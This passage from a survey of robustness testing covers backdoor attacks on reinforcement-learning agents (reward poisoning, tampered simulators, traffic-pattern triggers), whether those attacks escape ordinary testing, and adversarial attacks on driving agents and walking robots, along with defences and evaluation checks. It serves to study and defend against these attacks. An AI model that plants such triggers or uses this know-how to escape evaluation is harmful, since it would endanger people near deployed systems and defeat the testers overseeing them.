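An attacker who wants to avoid detection can plant a backdoor, which changes the agent's behaviour only when a trigger appears. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, were the first to plant one in a deep reinforcement learning agent. They added a small patch to the corner of a few of the game images used in training, and changed the rewards for those images so that one chosen action earned the highest reward. The agent learned to take that action when it saw the patch, just as it learns any other behaviour that earns reward. Because the other images kept their true rewards, it also learned to play the game.

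Altering 20,000 of 80 million training images, or 0.025%, was enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a visible patch. Across six Atari games, backdoored agents chose the attacker's action 99–100% of the time when the patch was visible. In Breakout, a backdoored agent averaged 660 steps before losing a life when the patch was absent and 24 when it was present. A normal agent averaged 613 steps without the patch and 723 with it. These averages vary by hundreds of steps, so the backdoored agent's ordinary play would not reveal the backdoor.

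An ordinary performance test can't reveal a backdoor if the trigger never appears, however many episodes it runs. The attacks and certificates for small perturbations will usually miss a backdoor too, because they cover slight changes to every input, while a trigger can be a large change to a few pixels. A tester could search over patches instead, but would have to guess the right kind of trigger.

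Later attacks became more reliable. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove that a fixed bonus for the attacker's chosen action can fail if other actions lead to larger rewards later. Their attack uses each finished episode to adjust the altered rewards so that they cancel out those later consequences. In six simulated tasks, including merging onto a highway, it triggered the chosen action 100% of the time, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. An adapted version of TrojDRL reached 57.2% on the highway task. On that task and a robot navigation task, the returns during training were indistinguishable from those of a clean run.

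SleeperNets requires access to the machine on which the agent trains. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered simulator can be enough. Its attack, Daze, does not read or change the rewards. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. These usually lead to poor results, so the developer's unmodified reward code penalizes the agent for ignoring the trigger.

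The researchers prove that, if acting at random is never optimal, the best policy in the tampered simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy in the original simulator. On HalfCheetah, with the trigger in 1% of training steps, the agent obeyed it 92.4% of the time. Its normal return was 1,628, against 1,736 for a clean agent. The standard deviations were about 100, so this difference alone would hardly raise suspicion.

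### Do backdoors work outside the simulator?

Rathbun and colleagues also put agents with the Daze backdoor on real robots. With the trigger in view, a wheeled robot at a crossing accelerated into another robot, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These demonstrations show that a backdoor can still work after the move from simulation to hardware, but not how often, because the 92–93% success rates reported for these two tasks come from simulation.

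In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a real TurtleBot3 robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The backdoor's trigger was a printed patch on the floor.

| Policy (trained with PPO) | Reaches goal without trigger | Obeys trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
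| BadRL, an attack that targets critical moments | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| The researchers' own attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets, which never failed in its own simulated tests, worked only about a fifth of the time here. According to the researchers, this happened because an attacker who places a patch on the floor controls part of the camera image but not the laser readings, so the network receives the patch in combinations that were absent from its training. Their own attack trained the network on many versions of the patch. Simulator results can therefore overstate the danger of a particular attack, but extra sensors are not a dependable defence.

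For a car, the trigger can be the way other vehicles move. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trained simulated driving agents on fixed sets of recorded data, 10% of which they had altered. In one version, the agent turned sharply left when two cars passed it at the same time, one on each side. On the easiest roads, it completed every trip without the trigger and none with it. Without the trigger, it failed 33% of trips on the hardest roads, compared with 18% for a clean agent, but it failed less often than the clean agent on medium roads, so a high failure rate may not be a reliable warning sign.

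At first, the agents also reacted to manoeuvres similar to the trigger, such as a single car passing, and failed every such trip. This would have made the backdoor much easier to find. The researchers removed most of these unintended reactions by adding examples of normal driving during similar manoeuvres. On the easiest roads, the failure rate after these manoeuvres fell from 100% to zero. A test with varied traffic could therefore come close to the trigger without revealing the backdoor.

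Planting a backdoor can be difficult. The evaluation team of TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in neural networks, tried more complicated cases, some with several agents and others with a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until conditions change. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes mixed results in both.

### What an evaluator can check

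Tools that look for backdoors in a trained network have had limited success. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for an input pattern that pushes a network towards one output. It recovered a pattern close to the real patch when the patch triggered a single action, but failed when the patch made the agent act at random. Another method, which groups the network's internal responses to its training images, missed the backdoor because so few images contained the patch.

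Chen and colleagues tested two defences that act during training. Smoothing the recorded vehicle paths cut the failure rate under the trigger from 100% to 21–31% when the planted action was braking, but left it at 100% when the action was a left turn. Limiting the influence of individual training examples didn't reduce failures. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a defence for use after training, based on planning ahead while the agent runs.

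Testers therefore have reason to check how the agent was made as well as how it behaves. The table shows what four checks should catch, judging from how each attack works. None of the studies above tested these checks together.

| Check | Should reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate stored rewards with a trusted copy of the reward code | FullCycle's reward attack, TrojDRL, SleeperNets | Daze, which leaves the reward code alone |
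| Run the same actions in a trusted simulator and compare the results | Daze | Changes made to the data after each episode |
| Compare each checkpoint's digital fingerprint with the original | Weights edited after training | Anything planted during training |
| Compare learning curves with clean runs | FullCycle's observation attack and stationary vehicles | SleeperNets, and probably Daze |

To check the rewards, the developer has to store the observations, actions and rewards that the network actually trained on. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea also suggest looking for unusually large rewards, which their attack sometimes needs. They recommend isolating the training system to make it harder for an attacker to reach.

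Rathbun, Lin and colleagues advise using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the developer can inspect. A tester can also send random actions to the simulator. These usually differ from the action the trigger calls for, so they incur the penalty more often than a trained agent's actions would. If the trigger appears in 1% of steps, 10,000 random actions should encounter it about 100 times. Domain randomisation complicates this test because it deliberately changes how the simulator responds. If the tester switches it off, a malicious simulator could switch off the tampering too.

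Checkpoints matter because an attacker may not need to take part in training. According to the summary in *Plan2Cleanse*, one of the attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) edits the weights of a finished network directly, without any training data. A digital fingerprint, or hash, shows whether a file has changed since the developer recorded the hash. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the network when the developer received it, so a developer who starts from someone else's checkpoint also needs to know how that network was trained.

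Comparing learning curves is the easiest check, and it can reveal crude damage before a long run is over. The evaluator should compare the disturbed run with several clean runs that use different seeds, because a single run may be unusually good or bad. The comparison must continue until the replay memory no longer contains clean experience from before the disturbance. At each checkpoint, the evaluator should test the agent in a separate, undisturbed environment with trusted reward code, since the training scores may be corrupted. If the curves match, the agent has probably learned the intended task, but it could still have a backdoor.

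## What do tests of driving agents show?

Driving agents that rarely crash in ordinary simulated traffic often crash when an attacker falsifies their readings or makes another car cut in front of them. Training against these disturbances lowers the crash rate, but usually leaves it far too high for real roads. Agents can also fail without an attacker when the roads or the other drivers differ from those in training. In most of these tests the simulator supplies the true position of every vehicle, so the tests provide little evidence about mistakes in reading camera images.

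### Falsified readings in a left turn

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method called IGCARL on unprotected left turns, where a car has to cross oncoming traffic that has the right of way. The agent drives in a simulation built with the traffic simulator SUMO. It receives its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only its acceleration and must reach the target lane within 30 decisions without a collision.

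The attacker resembles PA-AD. A learned network chooses a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient search looks for false readings that produce it. PA-AD is trained on the negative of the agent's reward, while this attacker is rewarded only for collisions. Fan and colleagues argue that an attacker rewarded for any loss in the agent's reward may only slow the car or make the ride uncomfortable.

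IGCARL trains the agent against this attacker under two constraints. The agent must choose actions on true readings that the attacker's value network rates as unlikely to end in a collision, and its action on false readings must stay close to what it would have chosen on true ones. The table gives the share of 200 test episodes that each agent completed without a collision. Unlike FullCycle's success rates, these figures come from finished agents.

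| Training method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| FNI, which aims for safe driving but ignores attacks | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% |
| DARRL, which trains against false readings | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

Nearly every failure in the table was a collision. At ε = 0.05, IGCARL collided in 12.8% of episodes, DARRL in 31.8% and PPO in 99%. A report needs both success and collision rates, however, because an agent can fail without colliding. At ε = 0.03, TD3, another standard algorithm the researchers tested, succeeded in 3.4% of episodes and collided in 45.3%. About half ended with neither, presumably because the car ran out of time.

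Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL raised the success rate by at least 27.9%. This is a relative increase, from 68.2% for DARRL to 87.2% for IGCARL, or 19 percentage points. At the smallest budget, IGCARL did slightly worse than plain SAC, which had no protection.

Both DARRL and IGCARL did better at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.03, even though a larger budget can't improve a given agent's worst case, because the attacker can still make the smaller changes. If the researchers did not retrain the agents for each budget, the attack at 0.05 missed failures that the attack at 0.03 found, and IGCARL's worst-case success rate at 0.05 is at most 74.5%.

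The study also shows that a policy can react little to altered observations and still be vulnerable to attack. The researchers took five observations from an episode and shifted them in the direction that changes the agent's action most. Among the agents they compared with IGCARL, TD3 reacted least, yet its performance collapsed against the learned attacker. Even when a policy reacts little at each moment, small errors can add up to a crash.

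### A few moments do most of the damage

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) returned to the same left turn but let the attacker interfere at no more than five of the 30 steps. At each step, the attacker sees the true readings, the acceleration the car is about to choose and how many perturbations remain. It then decides whether to interfere and which acceleration to aim for. Their training method, CARRL, is unrelated to the certification method of the same name described earlier.

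Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much damage five steps can do. The table shows collision rates.

| Agent | ε | Attack at every step | Attack at up to 5 of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.03 | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| SAC | 0.03 | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| SAC | 0.05 | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| DARRL | 0.03 | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| DARRL | 0.05 | 31.8% | 57.8% |

For PPO and SAC, attacking a sixth of the steps caused 85–93% as many collisions as attacking all of them. The comparison is imperfect because each study trained its own agents. DARRL's agents, for example, crashed in 18.3% of undisturbed episodes in the later study and only 1.5% in the earlier one, which may be why the weaker threat model appears to do them more harm.

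The timing of false readings matters so much because a car needs distance to stop. A car travelling at 13 m/s that brakes at 7.6 m/s² needs 13²/(2 × 7.6), or about 11 metres. If a false reading makes it speed up briefly 50 metres before the junction, it has time to correct the mistake. If false readings keep it from braking between 15 and 11 metres before an oncoming car's path, it can no longer stop in time, even if later readings are true. The car covers those four metres in about 0.3 seconds.

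An agent that trains against such rare attacks sees few examples of them, so CARRL stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and fills half of each training batch with attacked ones. It also limits how much the agent's choice of action may change under attack. In tests of 500 episodes for each of five training runs, CARRL succeeded 96.3% of the time at ε = 0.03 and 95.6% at ε = 0.05. The next best method reached 68.0% and 48.2%. At ε = 0.07, CARRL's success rate fell to 61.3% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 38.7%.

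CARRL also drives more slowly than PPO, averaging 11.0 m/s without an attack compared with 13.0 m/s. At 11 m/s a car needs only 8 metres to stop, so the lower speed may explain part of CARRL's advantage. Wei and colleagues describe the lower speed as a reasonable trade-off for safety, but they did not test an ordinary agent with a lower speed limit. Such a test would show how much of the improvement comes from the training itself.

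They also compared CARRL with a version trained against attacks at every step. When the attacker could interfere at every step, CARRL had fewer collisions than this version but also slightly fewer successes. The car must therefore have neither crashed nor finished the turn in more of CARRL's episodes.

Neither study converts ε into metres. If the software scales distances so that CARRL's sensing range of 200 metres becomes 1, then ε = 0.05 allows an error of ten metres, about two car lengths. With a different scale, the same ε could allow only a trivial error. Without the conversion, it is hard to say whether a faulty sensor could cause these failures, or only an attacker with access to the car's software.

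### How a generator makes another car cut in

An attacker does not need to touch a car's sensors to make it crash. Another driver can cut in front of it, and testers can search for the cut-ins that an agent handles worst. They usually begin with a recording of real traffic and change the path of one car. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, write the general task as

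δ* = arg max J(S, δ; π), where τ + δ is a valid path.

Here τ is the recorded path of the other car, δ is the change to it, S is the recorded scene, and J measures how much trouble the change causes for the policy π. The condition matters because an unrestricted search soon produces unrealistic paths. Nie and colleagues describe earlier methods that made cars spin on the spot or take turns that no real car could make.

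Many generators avoid this by starting from a network that predicts how drivers behave. The network looks at the traffic so far and proposes several paths for one nearby car. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) generate 32 and score each by a product of three probabilities:

P(path | traffic so far) × P(agent's response | path) × P(collision | path and response).

Suppose the agent's response is certain, so the middle factor is 1, and the network proposes three paths for a car in the next lane.

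| Path | Probability of the path | Probability of a collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Cuts in closely | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Swerves across the whole road | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

The generator selects the close cut-in over the swerve because the swerve, though more dangerous, almost never happens. The simulator then replays the scene with the new path while the agent drives.

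Nie and colleagues' generator, SAGE, lets the tester choose how aggressive the other car should be. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a prediction network to cause collisions and another to drive realistically. The tester can get any level of aggression in between, without further training, by averaging the two copies' weights in different proportions. During fine-tuning, the researchers always ranked a path that broke the map's rules, however dangerous, below one that followed them. At its most aggressive, SAGE had a line-crossing penalty of 1.1, compared with 9.1 for CAT, a generator from 2023.

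A generator's success rate depends heavily on the car it attacks. SAGE caused a collision in 76% of scenes and CAT in 95% when the car only followed its recorded path. The rates fell to 28% and 30% when the car was driven by a trained reinforcement learning agent, which could brake or swerve. A high collision rate against a car that can't react is therefore poor evidence about a driving agent.

### Meeting an unfamiliar generator

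An agent that trains against one generator may learn that generator's patterns instead of learning to drive defensively. To check for this, Nie and colleagues trained agents on different kinds of traffic and tested each agent on the kinds it had not trained on. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

| Trained on | SAGE traffic | CAT traffic | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
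| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% |

Each agent trained on hostile traffic had the lowest or nearly the lowest collision rate on the kind of traffic it had trained on. The CAT agent's rate rose from 30% to 39% under rule-based attacks, so testing it with CAT alone would have overstated its robustness. Among the agents trained on hostile traffic, the SAGE agent's results varied least, perhaps because it had met many levels of aggression in training. Some gaps are too small to interpret, since the results typically varied by two to five percentage points.

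Collision rates also don't show how far the agents got. In scenes with rule-based attacks, the agent that had trained on them completed only 56% of its route on average, while the SAGE agent completed 66%. In SAGE traffic, it also drove a third more slowly than the SAGE agent. Its low collision rate may therefore be partly due to timid driving.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports a larger comparison and introduces a generator called ADV-0. Its attacker is designed to lower the agent's whole return, so it can find failures that a search for collisions would miss, such as a car stalling at a junction. Fan and colleagues argue instead that an attacker should target only collisions. Both arguments are plausible, and the right choice probably depends on whether the tester wants to learn about crashes or about driving in general.

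ADV-0 chooses among the proposed paths at random, but gives more weight to those that should leave the agent with a low return:

probability of a path ∝ exp(−estimated return/T).

When T is close to zero, the generator always picks the most harmful path, and when T is large, it picks almost at random. Agents learned best at T = 0.1 and did worse when T was closer to zero, probably because the attacks were too hard for them early in training. ADV-0 also keeps retraining the network that proposes the paths, so that it keeps targeting the agent's weaknesses as they change.

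The researchers trained agents with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds per algorithm, then tested them in five kinds of traffic. The table gives average crash rates.

| Trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
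| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

Agents trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every kind of traffic, including recorded traffic with no attacker, so training on hostile traffic did not make them worse at ordinary driving. The specialisation that Nie and colleagues found does not appear in the table, where agents trained on CAT did no better in CAT traffic than agents trained on rule-based attacks. In recorded scenes that the researchers picked because they were dangerous or rare, ADV-0 agents had near misses 63% of the time when the other cars could react, compared with 90% for agents trained only on recorded traffic.

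These generators are not fully independent of one another. CAT, SAGE and ADV-0 all change the path of a car in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and all these tests ran in the simulator MetaDrive. The teams behind SAGE and ADV-0 also share institutions in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Montreal. Good results across these generators are evidence that an agent can handle many kinds of cut-in, but they don't show that it can handle a child running into the road or a truck losing its load.

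Simulating every candidate path in the search for harmful ones would be too slow, so ADV-0 estimates the agent's return by comparing each candidate with paths the agent drove recently. In full simulation, the attacks chosen this way left the agent with an average return of 29.9, while the most harmful of the same candidates would have left it with 27.6. The reported crash rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than a full search would find.

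The ADV-0 researchers also prove a lower limit on an agent's return in real traffic:

real return ≥ return under attack − [√2·γ·V_max / (1 − γ)] · √D.

V_max is the largest value a state can have, and D measures how far the attacker's traffic has moved from the original prediction network. With γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 140·V_max, so the limit is uninformative unless D is below about 0.00005. An attacker that has learned to cause crashes has almost certainly moved further than that. The proof helps explain why the attacker should stay close to normal traffic, but the evidence for ADV-0 comes from the experiments.

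### Could anyone have avoided the crash?

If a car in the next lane swerves into the agent's side at the last moment, no driver could prevent the collision, so the crash reveals as little about robustness as a fall from the narrow bridge described earlier. Such scenes are also useless for training, because the agent receives the same large penalty whatever it does. It may even learn to drive very timidly, since only caution lowers the overall risk.

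Mei and colleagues call a scene solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. Testing every policy is impossible, so they use a rule-based expert that is given the future paths of all the other cars. If the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route, the scene counts as solvable. They then fine-tune their generator on pairs of paths, one solvable and one not, to make it more likely to produce solvable ones.

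Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 out of about 15,400, or from 4% to 0.1%. Even a 4% rate matters because an attacker who picks the most dangerous of 32 candidates is especially likely to pick an unsolvable one. The new scenes were still dangerous. The shortest time to collision (the time left before impact if both cars kept going as they were) averaged 0.58 seconds both before and after fine-tuning.

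This definition is generous because the expert knows the future. The expert can brake for a cut-in before the other car has begun to move, which no real driver could do. It also follows fixed rules, so it may crash in a scene that a more skilful driver would survive. A stricter test would give the expert only the information that the agent can observe.

The researchers trained agents on 382 scenes and tested them on 98 others, with and without an attacker. The table shows the crash rates and how much they varied between training runs.

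| Training scenes | No attacker | With attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% ± 1.5 |
| CAT attacks | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% ± 2.0 |
| Solvable attacks in random order | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
| Solvable attacks, with difficult scenes more often | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate by about one percentage point without an attacker and 2.5 points with one. With 98 test scenes, one point is about one scene, so the first gain could easily be chance. Choosing which scenes to train on had a larger effect in normal traffic. Mei and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the current agent would succeed in a scene, and trained the agent more often on scenes where success seemed unlikely. The full method reached a crash rate of 16% in normal traffic with 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT.

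A tester with limited computing time could also use the predictor to decide which scenes to simulate first. The predictor's inputs are the agent's responses to 149 standard situations and to moments from earlier runs of the same scene. In the 10% of cases it rated most likely to fail, the agent failed 88.5% of the time. The test would still need some random scenes to catch failures the predictor misses.

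### Self-play drivers on unfamiliar roads

Hostile traffic tests usually change one car's behaviour at a time, while in self-play every car's behaviour changes because they all learn together. Driving styles vary in Gigaflow because each car's reward weights are chosen at random and given to it as part of its input.

The policy's 17.5 years between incidents amount to more than 3 million simulated kilometres. Sisask and colleagues list its results on outside benchmarks, where it also did very well. In Waymax, a simulator that replays recorded scenes from real roads, the other cars followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, while a car that repeated the human driver's recorded path collided in 0.61%. The human driver had been reacting to real traffic, so some of the replayed car's collisions happened only because the simulated cars behaved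 differently. On three benchmarks in the simulator CARLA, the policy scored between 92 and 99 out of 100.

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues tried to build on this approach for a car they hope to run in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two models on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. The models scored between 17 and 30 on the same three CARLA benchmarks. In Waymax, the better model collided in 2.2% of scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow's policy.

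Several differences could explain the gap. Gigaflow's policy had trained on CARLA maps before it was tested on the CARLA benchmarks, while the Tartu models had not trained on these roads. The Tartu models were also a tenth of the size and trained on much less driving. One trained on 57 years' worth, while Gigaflow's policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres, or roughly 9,000 years at the average speed of its long test.

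The researchers watched recordings of the failures and found problems they would have missed from the scores alone. In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they examined from their Transformer model, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red and was still in the junction when it did. Their own simulator permits this, but CARLA counts it as an offence. In the remaining 16%, the car drove round the red line through the oncoming lane, the loophole described in the first section. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, its reward was very similar. They don't know why it didn't use the same loophole.

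The agents also drove past stop signs. This was partly by design, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the researchers didn't want the car to stop at every yield sign. They reviewed 117 violations. In 62% there was nobody to yield to, and in 24% the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the other 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

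In another experiment, two cars using the trained policy approached the same junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a yield line. They never collided in 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the line from the agents, the outcome changed in only one scenario. Which car went first evidently depended on how the two cars moved, and the agents ignored the road markings.

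This works as long as the other driver is willing to negotiate. A human on the main road usually assumes that the car on the side road will wait. In CARLA, where the other cars follow their own rules, some of the agents' attempts to overtake ended with two cars stopped face to face, neither giving way. The agents also treated pedestrians inconsistently. They stopped for 39% of the people waiting at a crossing and drove in front of 15% of those already walking across it. The reward had no term specifically for pedestrians.

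Human driving data may help with such conventions, as Cornelisse and colleagues propose. Training on more varied roads helps with unfamiliar layouts. In 2026 results, at-fault collisions with rule-based traffic fell from 42.8% to 3.8% as the number of training maps rose from 10 to 50,000. An agent trained on only ten maps can apparently learn habits that suit those roads in particular. Testers would not see this from a low collision rate on the training maps, so they should hold back some maps from training.

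The traffic in a benchmark can also hide the benefits of self-play. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by the car maker Xiaomi, describes a policy that normally trains among recorded and rule-based cars. In an optional self-play version, which the engineers use for real-world deployment, the policy also controls some of the other cars. This version did only slightly better on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded drives. The engineers attribute this to nuPlan's rule-based traffic, which doesn't reward an agent for interacting more naturally. For the same reason, the 3.8% collision rate above is little evidence of how well the agent would interact with people.

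### When the car starts in the wrong place

Some tests start the car slightly off its lane or at an unusual speed, as might happen after a skid or a late take-over from a human. V-Max, a framework for training and comparing driving agents in simulation, includes a comparison in which imitation performed worse after these starts than reinforcement learning or hand-written rules.

An agent that learns by acting can practise recovering from mistakes, while one that imitates recordings rarely sees mistakes. A rule such as "steer towards the lane centre" works from almost any position.

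The ADV-0 experiments gave a similar result. PlanTF and SMART, two planners that had learned from recorded driving, had crash rates of 35.7% and 39.6%. Fine-tuning against hostile traffic cut these to 26.3% and 30.5%, still slightly higher than the reinforcement learning agents' rates. The researchers suggest that the planners struggle to recover once an attack has pushed them into unfamiliar states. They also note that the planners react more slowly, because they commit to a short path before planning again. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

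### Exact positions and camera images

The agents in the left-turn tests receive vehicle positions as numbers, which are accurate except where the attacker changes them. Gigaflow's policy and the Tartu models also receive lists of objects and road lines. The hostile-traffic studies likewise test how an agent responds to other cars, not whether it can detect them in a camera image. Sisask and colleagues say their models must be trained with hidden objects and detection errors before they could work on a real car.

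Leaving cameras out is practical because a simulator can easily move a car in a list of positions, while a recorded video still shows the car where it really was. To test a camera-based agent, the simulator has to redraw the whole scene from the agent's new viewpoint at every step. The ADV-0 researchers expect that extending their method to cameras would require a simulator that can also calculate how changes in the scene affect the image.

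To make training practical, some recent systems use two networks. A small teacher learns by reinforcement learning with exact positions, and a larger student then learns to produce the same driving from images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips. The researchers then adapted only the part of the student that processes images, so that it could handle real camera footage. They tested the adapted student in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. The table compares its driving scores with those of the same network architecture trained on human driving.

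| Difficulty | Trained on human driving | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Self-play produced a slightly better average, but almost all of the improvement came from scenes of medium difficulty. It did clearly worse in the extreme scenes. Xiaomi's camera-based planner, which also learned from a teacher with exact positions, later averaged 46.6. That is still low compared with its teacher's scores above 90 on nuPlan, although the two benchmarks measure different things.

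HUGSIM measures how well a camera-based agent drives as the traffic gets harder, but it doesn't search for the image that would do the most harm. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier, smaller-scale attack in which a specially designed visual patch in the scene steered a reinforcement learning driver towards a state the attacker had chosen. The left-turn experiments give no basis for predicting how today's much larger camera-based planners would respond to such a patch.

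Errors in perception also differ from the small independent errors that ε allows. A camera system may miss a dark car for half a second, or detect one lorry as two cars. The teacher never makes such mistakes, so it can't demonstrate how to drive when they happen. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the teacher's input includes the pedestrian and it slows down, while the student's input shows only the van. The student may learn to slow down for every parked van, or for none. To find out which, a tester would have to compare how the student drives past vans with and without someone behind them.

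## What do tests of robots and large robot models show?

Small, well-timed disturbances can make walking robots fall, even ones that have handled caves and mountains, but retraining against those disturbances removes much of the weakness. The best large robot models now handle changes in lighting, background and camera position well, at least in simulation. Most still fail when objects swap places or when the instruction asks for something new in a familiar scene. The walking controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and most of the large models by imitation, so differences between the two groups don't show which kind of training produces more robust robots.

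### Making a walking robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, both trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. The simpler controller doesn't sense the terrain and uses 48 numbers, such as joint positions and body speed. The other also uses the height of the ground at 208 points and information from recent steps. This second controller was part of the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

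Against the stronger controller, the attacker could disturb three things:

- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3° about each axis
- the operator's commands, by asking for speeds of up to 0.5 m/s and turns of up to 0.5 radians per second
- the feet, by applying forces of up to 15 N, which imitate stumbling and slipping

These limits are modest. Motion-capture cameras showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. A force of 15 N is about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Each disturbance could change by only a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

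As in SA-RL, the researchers froze the controller and trained a second network to attack it. They used PPO for this training. Every 0.02 seconds, the attacker received the same observations as the controller and chose the next disturbance within the limits.

To make the robot fall, the researchers set the reward at each step to

−1 + 0.1·g + 0.05·(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5·Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ|/τⱼ,max − 1).

The −1 applies until the robot fails. The number g rises from −1 when the robot stands to 1 when it lies on the ground, ωₓ and ω_y measure how fast the body rocks, and the last term counts motor torques above their limits. The extra terms give the attacker a measure of its progress before it causes its first fall. With other weights, the attacker learned to make the body hit a front leg or to overload a knee motor.

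Without further restrictions, such attackers tend to produce disturbances that jump between the largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised large weights in the attacker's network, which made the disturbances smoother.

They also tried rewarding the attacker with the negative of the controller's own reward, as SA-RL does, but this attacker never learned to make the robot fall. The controller's reward covers things like following commands and saving energy. A fall ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a robot that walks badly keeps receiving penalties, so the attacker got more reward by keeping the robot upright but walking badly. Similarly, Fan and colleagues rewarded their attacker only for collisions in their driving tests.

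### Random pushes, human testers and combined attacks

In simulation, Shi and colleagues had the simple controller walk the robot forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while they pushed its body with up to 100 N along each axis. They tried constant pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes always at full strength, and short impacts. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials of these pushes, but the learned attacker made it fall every time with the same force limit.

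Human testers did little better than random pushes. The researchers had 100 volunteers with a background in robotics push the simulated robot with a joystick and override some of its commands. Each had five minutes, and only three of the volunteers made the robot fall. The best of them took 4.0 seconds on average, while the learned attacker took 1.38 seconds, even though it had no access to the joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. The volunteers had little time to practise, so these results don't show how well an expert could do.

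The robot with the contest-winning controller was harder to topple. The attacker failed when it used only orientation errors, only bad commands or only foot forces, but it succeeded with any two together. Testing one type of disturbance at a time would therefore have revealed no weakness. On simulated stairs, the attacker turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then used the step to tip it over.

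Controllers that don't use neural networks can have this problem too. Shi and colleagues also made a simulated Unitree A1 robot fall whose controller plans its steps from an explicit model of the physics.

### From the simulator to the real robot

The researchers then attacked the contest-winning controller on a real ANYmal. They could not reproduce precise foot forces on hardware, so they used only orientation errors and commands. The robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3° but stayed up with errors of up to 2°. Both results matched the simulation. To protect the robot, the researchers stopped the 3° run just before the robot hit the ground.

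This is good evidence that the weakness is not just a quirk of the simulator. It is weaker evidence of how often such a fall would happen in normal use. The robot can make a 3° error by itself, but the attacker also chose the commands and timed everything to do the most harm. Shi and colleagues consider the risk too large to ignore but do not estimate its probability.

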